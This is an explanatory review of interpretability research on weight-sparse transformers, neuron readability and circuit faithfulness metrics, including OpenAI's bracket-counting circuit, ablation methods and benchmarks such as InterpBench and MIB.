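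4. The head copies the quote type to the last position. A positive value raises the logit of the double closing quote, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

As an invented example of the attention step, suppose that the opening quote has a score of 6 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. The softmax then gives the quote about 98% of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for all other tokens, the head writes +0.98 or −0.98, and the text inside the string hardly affects the result.

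The separate quote detector matters because a head that used the quote type as its key would attend to one kind of quote and not the other.

Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model closes strings on the prompts in their task. They also found that, on ordinary training data, the channel the attention head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They picked this example because it is unusually clean, and some other nodes in the circuit are not monosemantic.

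Treating the query as constant is a simplification that holds less well outside the task. When the team fixed the query to a constant across all the training data, the average loss per token rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output altogether. The first increase is about 18% of the second, which suggests that the query sometimes carries information on other kinds of text.

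### Counting brackets, and two predicted failures

The second circuit decides whether to close a list in Python with `]` or `]]`. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs one bracket, and a nested list such as `[[1, 2` needs two. The model has 475 million weights in total, most of them zero. The team is "reasonably confident" in this account of how it works:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which act as bracket detectors.
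2. A head in layer 2 adds the three together in one value channel. Its queries are close to zero and its keys are constant, so every token gets an equal share of its attention. The head's output is therefore the average of the bracket detector over all the tokens so far. It writes this average to channel 1249, which represents nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses that channel as its query and turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. If the average is high enough, it writes a positive value that raises the logit of `]]`.

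The third step depends on an attention sink, an extra number b that the model learns for each head. It enters the softmax as though there were one more token with nothing to copy. If token i has a score of sᵢ, the head gives it a weight of

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

When the scores are well below b, the sink receives nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing, whereas scores well above b shift nearly all the attention to the tokens. Because the exponential grows so fast, a modest change in the query can switch the head from off to on.

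This mechanism measures how common opening brackets are in the text so far, which correlates with depth in typical prompts but is not a count of depth. This account can be used to predict where the model should go wrong. The table below uses invented numbers. The detector is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, each token's score in layer 4 is 160 times the average, and the sink is 15.

| Text so far | Average | Attention on tokens | Output | Correct? |
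|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list, 1 opening bracket in 20 tokens | 0.05 | 2% | `]` | Yes |
| Nested list, 2 in 20 tokens | 0.10 | 98% | `]]` | Yes |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket, 2 in 20 tokens | 0.10 | 98% | `]]` | No |
| Long nested list, 2 in 40 tokens | 0.05 | 4% | `]` | No |

Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of failure on the full, unpruned model. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. They also made nested lists longer, which dilutes the average. The model started to close these lists with one bracket, and the errors tracked the falling activation of channel 1249.

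These tests are stronger evidence than a good score on the original task. Pruning selected the circuit for its performance on ordinary prompts, so it was expected to do well on them, but pruning did not select for mistakes on long lists. A model that kept a correct count of open and closed brackets would not be expected to fail in these two ways.

Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. The paper concludes that the weakness is not specific to weight-sparse models. This shared failure is weaker evidence that dense models use the same averaging circuit, because a model could fail on long lists for other reasons.

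The published diagram of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but producing it took more manual work than producing the string circuit's. In the model, attention in layer 3 also writes to channel 1249. One of its heads does essentially the same calculation as the layer 2 head, and another copies that head's result. The researchers decided that layer 3 was only amplifying the signal, so they removed it and scaled up the output of layer 2 to compensate. They did something similar with the last MLP block.

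The authors acknowledge that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition, because it treats several parts as one when they may differ. To check, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a fixed multiple of layer 2's, plus a constant, across the training data. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. For the last MLP block, the figures were 0.000058 and 0.000269. The simple replacements therefore account for roughly four-fifths of these parts' effect on the loss. The diagram does not explain the remainder, which may have nothing to do with brackets.

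### Following the type of a variable

The third circuit is a partial success. Near the start of the prompt, the variable `current` is initialized as an empty set or an empty string. Later the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

The researchers inspected the circuit and believe it works in two steps, using the same method as an induction head. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` onto the token that holds the starting value, `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 uses it as a query, finds the token with the matching name and copies the type from there.

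The account covers seven attention channels. Gao and colleagues present it as a rough outline because this circuit does not divide neatly into parts that each have one meaning. The variable in this version of the task is always called `current`, so the result does not show how the model handles variable names in general.

The team hopes eventually to find circuits by reading a model's connections directly, without choosing a task first. This would be easier if each part had few connections to the rest of the network, so the team counted every edge attached to the parts it had described, including edges the task does not need.

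| Circuit | Parts described | Edges attached to them |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts left out of the account |
| Type of a variable | 7 attention channels | 100 |

They are optimistic that someone could understand the string circuit this way. They think it would be difficult for the bracket circuit and may be difficult for the variable circuit.

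In a later post, *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, the project's lead author compares these results with Wang and colleagues' indirect object identification circuit. The lead author considers the behaviours roughly as complex, but the sparse circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons instead of 26 whole attention heads. The lead author acknowledges that the comparison is harder because Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, while the OpenAI team built new ones to be easier to explain.

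### Costs and remaining problems

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Modern AI chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply whole blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. A weight-sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, so the chip either multiplies blocks that are almost entirely zeros or uses its slower units.

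Training is also inefficient, because the optimiser has to process every weight, including those that are currently zero, and annealing keeps the model far denser for much of training than it will be at the end. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement, but they argue that even purpose-built hardware could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. They therefore do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. Their preliminary alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two.

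Pruning also leaves some nodes that barely affect the task, which the researchers removed by hand to get clean circuits. They would prefer to prune edges directly, but they prune nodes because it is computationally simpler.

Polysemantic nodes also remain, especially in circuits for harder tasks. A concept is often still spread over several nodes that also do other work, though much less than in dense models. The paper suggests that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that its models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while sparse autoencoders often have millions of features.

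The paper calls nodes chosen at random from the whole model "somewhat interpretable", and the lead author's post says they are generally not nearly as interpretable as those in the published circuits.

Some nodes carry information in how strongly they are active, as well as in whether they are active at all. One node in the bracket task has three meaningful activation levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. To test how common this is, the team forced every node in a circuit to take one of just two values. Many circuits still worked, though the results were noisy. Models with more nonzero weights tended to perform better under this restriction, but those with fewer had smaller circuits, so the sparsest model is not the most readable by every measure.

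The authors also accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test.

Gao and colleagues presented the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. OpenAI released the models, the pruned circuits and a program for viewing them. Since February 2026, one of the models has also been available as *CircuitGPT-Python* on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the insides of neural networks. Other researchers have begun to use the released models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights can be explained one at a time, without first choosing a task.

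## Whether sparse weights make a network easier to understand

Researchers who call one network more interpretable than another may mean that its circuits are smaller, that each part has one role that fits in a short description, or that a person or a program can use the explanations, for instance to predict what the network will do next. A network can improve in one of these ways and not the others. For example, a circuit with only ten nodes is little help if nobody can tell what the nodes do, and a network of clearly labelled neurons may still use 100,000 of them to predict one word.

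### Circuit size on English text

Gao and colleagues measured their 16-fold reduction on Python tasks by counting edges. In 2026, Jacob Drori repeated the comparison on small transformers trained on SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories. Drori counted nodes instead, which makes the comparison with dense models fairer.

In the first of three tasks, the model reads a clause about a named person and continues with "he" or "she". The second is a simplified version of indirect object identification, where the model reads something like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and must choose "him" over "her". In the third, the model ends a short sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

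On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The punctuation prompts were real sentences from the training data, whereas the other prompts followed a fixed template. That might explain the weaker result, but one task is not enough to tell.

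Circuit size also depended heavily on the type of ablation. Drori set pruned nodes to zero rather than to their mean values because this usually gave much smaller circuits. The first pronoun task needed about 10 nodes under zero ablation and about 100 under mean ablation. Drori later questioned this choice because other tests suggested that some of the small circuits do not work the way the full model does.

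### Deleting weights after training

Deleting most of the weights from an ordinary trained model would take much less compute than training a sparse one. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether this also gives smaller circuits. The main experiments used DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, mostly with Wanda, which deletes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and input activation.

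Pruning a model lowers its accuracy, so engineers usually finetune it afterward, which means training it a little more. Finetuning also changes unpruned models, so Zhang gave an unpruned copy of DeiT-III the same finetuning as a control.

Zhang scored how well the neurons most important to a class distinguish it from other classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Finetuning lowered the score from 0.853 in the original model to 0.773 in the dense control. The model that was both pruned by 70% and finetuned scored 0.791, so pruning reversed a little of the drop. Without the control, pruning would have looked like the cause of the drop.

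Zhang used learned masks and mean ablation, as Gao and colleagues had, to find the nodes that reproduce the model's own decision about one class. Zhang compared circuits for 100 classes, trimming them until they all matched their models equally well.

| Measure | Original | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| How cleanly the MLP weights split into groups (higher is cleaner) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
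| Circuit size, as a share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Weights feeding the circuit, as a share of the remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The pruned circuits contained about three times fewer weights than the original ones at 70% pruning, and about nine times fewer at 90%. However, deleting the same shares of a model's weights at random would shrink any circuit's weight count by factors of about 3.3 and 10. The pruned circuits also had slightly more nodes than the original ones. At 70% pruning, finetuning alone accounted for part of this increase, and pruning accounted for the rest.

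These circuits did contain what the model needed for each class. Zhang pruned the model without finetuning it and then put back only the deleted weights that lay inside one class's original circuit. This reversed 93% of the drop in the probability the model gave the correct class. Putting back the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. For pictures of American alligators, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% once the circuit's weights were back.

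The slight growth in circuit size is less certain, because pruned models are fragile. Freezing a random tenth of the nodes left the original model with 76% of its accuracy and the 70%-pruned models with about half of theirs. Mean ablation may therefore make pruned circuits look larger than they are. When Zhang resampled activations instead, the circuits in one of the 90%-pruned models were no longer clearly larger than the original's, but they weren't clearly smaller either.

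None of this contradicts the OpenAI result. Gao and colleagues forced most weights to zero during training, whereas pruning removes weights from a network that learned with all of them available. Zhang hypothesises that this difference matters because sparse training could organise the computation around having few connections, and suggests testing the idea by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

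### Explaining one weight at a time

A smaller circuit is easier to understand only if its parts can be described. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim tested this on the smallest possible part, a single nonzero weight, by examining when each weight matters across general text.

Their procedure sets one MLP weight to zero and records the passages where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions. Each is a short Python function that returns true or false at every token, for example by checking whether the token is `import` or `from`.

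To score a description, the researchers switch the weight off everywhere except where the description is true. They then do the reverse, leaving the weight on only where the description is false. If L₀ is the model's normal loss and L₋ is its loss with the weight off everywhere, the two scores are

recovery = 1 − (L_true − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)
inverse = 1 − (L_false − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. Leaving the weight on only where the description is true gives 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Leaving it on only where the description is false gives 2.3408, so inverse is 0.2. A good description has high recovery and low inverse. The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus inverse, which is 0.8 here, above the pass mark of 0.75.

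The researchers reject any description that is true for more than half of all tokens, because a description that was true for every token would get a perfect score and explain nothing. The `import` or `from` description is a real example, for a weight in the OpenAI model, and had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

With 100 attempts per weight, some descriptions will fit the sample text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rescored the winning description on text not used to write or choose it. The strictest measure, the robust rate, uses ten separate slices of new text. A weight counts toward this rate only if its average score passes the threshold and is reliably above a baseline for uninterpretable weights.

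| Model | Same text | New text, one slice | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (SimpleStories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (SimpleStories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and a training set. Their robust rates differ by a factor of about six. The other two models differ in many ways besides sparsity, including their training data.

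These rates exclude weights that are exactly zero, which need no explanation. About 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero, and most of its advantage over the dense model comes from having fewer weights to explain. If each model had 100,000 MLP weights, the sparse one would have about 2,000 to explain, of which roughly 190 would have a robust description and about 1,800 would remain unexplained. The dense one would have about 1,500 weights with robust descriptions and 98,500 unexplained.

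Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of them may have clear roles that the method cannot express, because its descriptions mostly check one token and its neighbours. Such descriptions cannot track whether the text is inside an open string, for example, as one channel in OpenAI's string circuit does. Many other weights have almost no effect on the loss. Among the sparse models' high-impact weights, about a quarter had robust descriptions.

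Pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A description only covers when a weight matters, not what it contributes at those moments.

Descriptions of single weights can include detail that a label for the whole neuron leaves out. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model fires mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The descriptions of those weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

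### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

Training with sparse weights makes the most sense if dense models are hard to read, and superposition is the usual explanation for why they are. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the best-known examples of superposition were mistakes, including some he helped find in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model.

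In one example, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. Another neuron responded to both cars and cats. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he now thinks it detects a V shape they share.

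Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the model with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of them became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had separate ones for different kinds of car. If superposition made neurons hard to interpret, neurons in the smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated concepts.

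For language models, he reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. By his estimate, about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He sees this as one concept growing offshoots, but another reader might count two or three. The figure also changes with how many weak activations the researcher includes, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise.

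Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid part of this problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output. They describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active for both a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and the author of a Gospel (John the Evangelist). The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them.

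None of this refutes the finding that the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored more features than they had dimensions. The dispute is over how far that finding explains the neurons of large models. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that models use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. Her reasons include that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

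If she is right, sparse weights could still help where readable neurons do not. Only two of the 17 parts Gao and colleagues described in their three circuits are MLP neurons. The other 15 are channels, and there is no particular reason to treat the channels of a dense model's residual stream as natural units.

### Readable neurons, but a great many of them

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed Cammarata's essay with measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. This result concerns sparse activations rather than sparse weights. They also found that most neurons have a single role or one dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic.

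*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four dense families tested, though only 1.4-fold in one.

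The group also points out that Goodfire's figure leaves out the shared expert, a block of neurons that runs on every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of about 8%.

These numbers are far larger than the 200 or so neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for subject–verb agreement in Llama. But choosing between "is" and "are" uses only a small part of what the model has learned, whereas keeping the loss nearly unchanged means preserving almost all of its predictions. A dense model can therefore have a compact circuit for one narrow task even if accounting for all its predictions takes hundreds of thousands of neurons. Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits were also for single tasks, so their small size does not show that a whole sparse model would be easy to understand.

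The news summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

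### Explanations that people and programs can use

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's descriptions are programs, so running them on new text shows where a weight should matter. Tigges and colleagues similarly tested written descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This test is fairly easy because knowing the neuron's general topic may be enough to pass it.

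In a harder test, the language model had to predict a neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly. Substituting these predictions for the ablated neuron's real activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also helped in writing text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

These figures cannot show whether sparse models have more useful explanations than dense ones, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored single weights in very small models, while Tigges and colleagues scored whole neurons in a model with 35 billion weights.

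The pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that results like Goodfire's depend on which texts the researchers used, and would like to see the same methods applied to gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. OpenAI's bracket circuit meets this standard in at least one case. It predicts that a stray bracket in a comment will make the model close a later list incorrectly, which few readers would expect from the prompt alone.

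## Faithfulness: what it means for a circuit to match the model

Researchers at OpenAI used their bracket circuit to predict mistakes that the full model then made. Few published circuits have evidence of that kind, and most come with a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit's output matches the model's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A good score supports the claim that the circuit is sufficient to reproduce the model's output, but it is much weaker evidence that the model uses the circuit. The score also depends on how the researchers set up the test.

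### Four criteria and the usual scores

Let M be the full model and C a circuit inside it. For any set of parts S, let F(S) be the average score on the task when the parts in S run normally and the researcher ablates the rest. A backslash means "without", so M \ C is the model with the circuit ablated.

- Sufficiency: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Necessity: F(M \ C) is far worse than F(M).
- Completeness: for every subset K of the circuit, F(C \ K) is close to F(M \ K). In other words, the same damage hurts the circuit and the full model equally.
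- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, F(C \ {v}) is clearly worse than F(C).

Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness includes the first two criteria as special cases. If K is empty, the condition is sufficiency. If K is the whole circuit, the model without the circuit must do as badly as a model with every part ablated, which is necessity. The other subsets are hard to check because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them.

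Wang and colleagues also use a looser form of minimality, in which a part only has to matter after the researcher has removed some other set of parts. They need this because removing one of two interchangeable parts has no effect while the other remains.

The most common score is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

F(C) / F(M) × 100%

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit scored 87% by this measure. The main alternative is the KL divergence, whose formula is

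Σₜ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability the full model gives to token t, and q(t) is the circuit's. A third option is the circuit's own loss on the task, which Gao and colleagues used for pruning. The three scores can disagree, as in this invented case with two possible answers:

| | Probability of the right answer | Logit difference recovered | KL divergence | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
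| Full model | 90% | 100% | 0 | 0.11 |
| Circuit A | 80% | 63% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Circuit B | 99% | 209% | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Circuit B is better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain. It scores better than circuit A on task loss but worse on KL divergence. Scores this far above 100% occur in practice. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in a small model whose logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's on one kind of ambiguous sentence. As the researchers added more parts to the circuit, the ratio moved towards 1, but not steadily, so a larger circuit sometimes matched the model less closely.

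### A network with three units

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much the four criteria leave open. It has one input x and three units:

v₁ = ReLU(x), v₂ = ReLU(x), v₃ = x

Its output is v₁ − v₂ + v₃. The first two units always cancel, so the output is x. Suppose a researcher tests circuits with zero ablation on inputs between 0 and 1.

| Units left running | Output for x from 0 to 1 | Output for negative x |
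|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | x | x |
| v₂, v₃ | 0 | x |
| v₁, v₃ | 2x | x |
| v₁, v₂ | 0 | 0 |
| v₁ | x | 0 |
| v₂ | −x | 0 |
| v₃ | x | x |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The researcher might start with the whole network and try removing one unit at a time. Each removal changes the output, so all three units seem necessary. A greedy search such as ACDC would stop there and return the entire network. But v₃ is sufficient on its own, because removing v₁ and v₂ together leaves the output unchanged.

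On the inputs tested, v₁ is also sufficient on its own. Both one-unit circuits are necessary, since ablating either unit in the full network changes the output to 0. They are complete because a one-unit circuit has only two subsets to check, the empty set and the unit itself, and those checks are the tests for sufficiency and necessity. They are also minimal, since each has only one unit. Two different explanations therefore get perfect scores on all four tests. In one, v₁ and v₂ cancel and v₃ supplies the output, while in the other, v₂ and v₃ cancel and v₁ supplies it.

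At x = −0.5, the network and v₃ alone both output −0.5, but v₁ alone outputs 0. No score computed only on inputs from 0 to 1 could have revealed this difference.

The example also shows that "minimal" needs a more careful definition. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four strengths of it:

1. A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one part whose removal breaks it.
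2. In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single part breaks it.
3. In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of parts breaks it.
4. A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest working circuit in the network.

The whole three-unit network is locally minimal but not subset-minimal. These two notions would be the same if adding parts to a working circuit could never break it, because a researcher could then put back all but one of a removable group and still have a working circuit. Here v₃ works alone, but adding v₂ breaks it.

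A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest one that works. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network that takes two binary inputs, a and b, and always outputs b. One unit holds a and another holds "a exclusive-or b", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Together these two units give the right output, and neither works alone, so they form a subset-minimal circuit. But another unit in the network holds b and is enough by itself.

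A single greedy pass may not produce a locally minimal circuit. Repeating the pass until it removes no more parts guarantees local minimality, but the number of tests can then grow with the square of the number of parts.

### Backup parts and self-repair

Completeness became a criterion because Wang and colleagues found that ablating all the name movers in the IOI circuit at once reduced the logit difference by a surprisingly small 5%.

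Eight other heads, the backup name movers, had made up for the loss. Four of them had behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The other four were less selective, and one of them mostly attended to the wrong name. A researcher who relied on this ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backup components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. In their experiments on factual recall, ablating one attention layer caused another to partly compensate for it. Late MLP layers also lowered the score of the model's most likely answer.

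Self-repair is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure from the DeepMind work that it restores about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, if a part adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, ablating it would lower that logit by only about 0.6. This drop is still detectable, but it greatly understates the part's normal contribution.

To check the IOI circuit for missing parts, Wang and colleagues removed the same sets of heads from the circuit and the full model, then compared their logit differences. The two values stayed close when the sets were chosen at random or consisted of one whole group. Wang and colleagues then used a greedy search to find sets that made the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit therefore leaves out something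 the model can use for the task.

They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. One likely reason is that the simpler circuit has no negative name movers to lower its logit difference. A researcher who compared only these gaps would have picked the simpler circuit, even though random removals easily showed that it was incomplete.

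Redundancy also affects which patching experiment can find a part. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. In an AND-like arrangement, the output needs both A and B, while in an OR-like arrangement, either is enough. Noising tests what breaks the behaviour, so noising one part at a time finds A and B in the AND case but misses them in the OR case. Denoising one part at a time tests what restores the behaviour and has the opposite result.

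| Arrangement | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | The behaviour breaks, so the test finds both | Nothing changes, so the test misses both |
| A OR B | Nothing changes, so the test misses both | The behaviour returns, so the test finds both |

Backup heads are OR-like, so noising them one at a time tends to miss them. AND-like arrangements are common where a later part combines two pieces of information. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the head does nothing if the word "Peace" is still corrupted. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, but this doesn't show that the neuron produces the answer on its own, because its restored activation was computed from a run in which both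 words were present.

### How the ablation changes the verdict

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods in seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two studies used the same method. The studies differed in the size of the units they ablated, whether they ablated nodes or edges, the values they substituted, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether they ablated the circuit or everything outside it.

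They then retested the IOI circuit to see how much these choices matter. The original 87% came from replacing whole heads with their averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Other reasonable choices gave different answers:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Edges at specific token positions come closest to what Wang and colleagues had actually proposed, and that version had a median well above 100%.
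- Ablating at every token position lowered the score.
- Resampling whole heads from other prompts gave lower scores than using averages.
- Computing the averages from more prompts raised the score.

The faithfulness score even depends on whether you average the logit differences before or after converting them to percentages. In an invented example, the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Taking the percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Their IOI circuit matches the model on average but often fails to match it on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found some prompts where it recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, and even the middle half of the prompts spanned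 a range of up to 50 percentage points.

To test whether one of these methods is correct, Miller and colleagues used transformers made with Tracr, a program that compiles a short algorithm directly into a transformer's weights, so researchers can determine the correct circuit from the algorithm. One such model calculates the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. Its attention head uses one particular edge only to get the position of each token.

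Whether this edge belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling the edge from another prompt changes nothing, and the circuit can do without it. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the circuit needs the edge. Conmy and colleagues had tested search methods that used resampling against a circuit defined by zero ablation, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When compared with the circuit defined by resampling, all three methods they had tested scored perfectly.

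Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Studying how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next requires zero ablation, because mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that prediction intact. Mean ablation is suitable for the narrower question of which name it predicts. Two faithfulness scores are comparable only if they come from the same kind of test.

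### Benchmarks

Compiled transformers have tidy weights that look little like those of a trained network. *InterpBench* (2024) tries to provide more realistic models with known circuits by training 86 small transformers to implement circuits generated with Tracr. On these models, ACDC was substantially better at finding the true circuit than the learned-mask methods tested, and about as good as EAP-IG. Each model runs only one simple algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once, so a method that works on these models may still fail on a language model. *InterpBench* argues that if a method fails even on these models, it is unlikely to do better on harder ones.

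*MIB* ranks methods by faithfulness because it covers language models whose true circuits are unknown. As Arad and colleagues describe, developers submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for every component, and the benchmark computes the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A method does well if even its small circuits are faithful, and it gains little from one lucky choice of size. The final ranking uses a private test set, so developers cannot tune their methods to it.

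InterpBench measures whether a method recovers a known mechanism. A high rank on MIB shows that a method finds small circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour under the benchmark's ablation. The three-unit network shows that a circuit can reproduce this behaviour without being the right explanation.

### When the score favours the worse circuit

Search methods use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, so better circuits need to score higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using four tasks with published circuits, including IOI and Greater-Than, and ten InterpBench models. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit might match the model better simply by keeping more of it.

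Each circuit received two scores. The first was an ordinary faithfulness score, usually KL divergence, on 100 prompts. The second, Q, was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model (or, for Greater-Than, a valid year) on 100 other prompts. A pair of circuits counted as misranked when the one with the better faithfulness score had the lower Q.

They first made the candidates by swapping parts of a known circuit for parts outside it, so a search method could not have caused the errors. With resampling, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks. Zero ablation was much worse. On Greater-Than, it raised misranking from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuits it wrongly preferred had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

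The next test used circuits from real search methods. These are the results for the four language-model tasks with resampling:

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP (learned masks) | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

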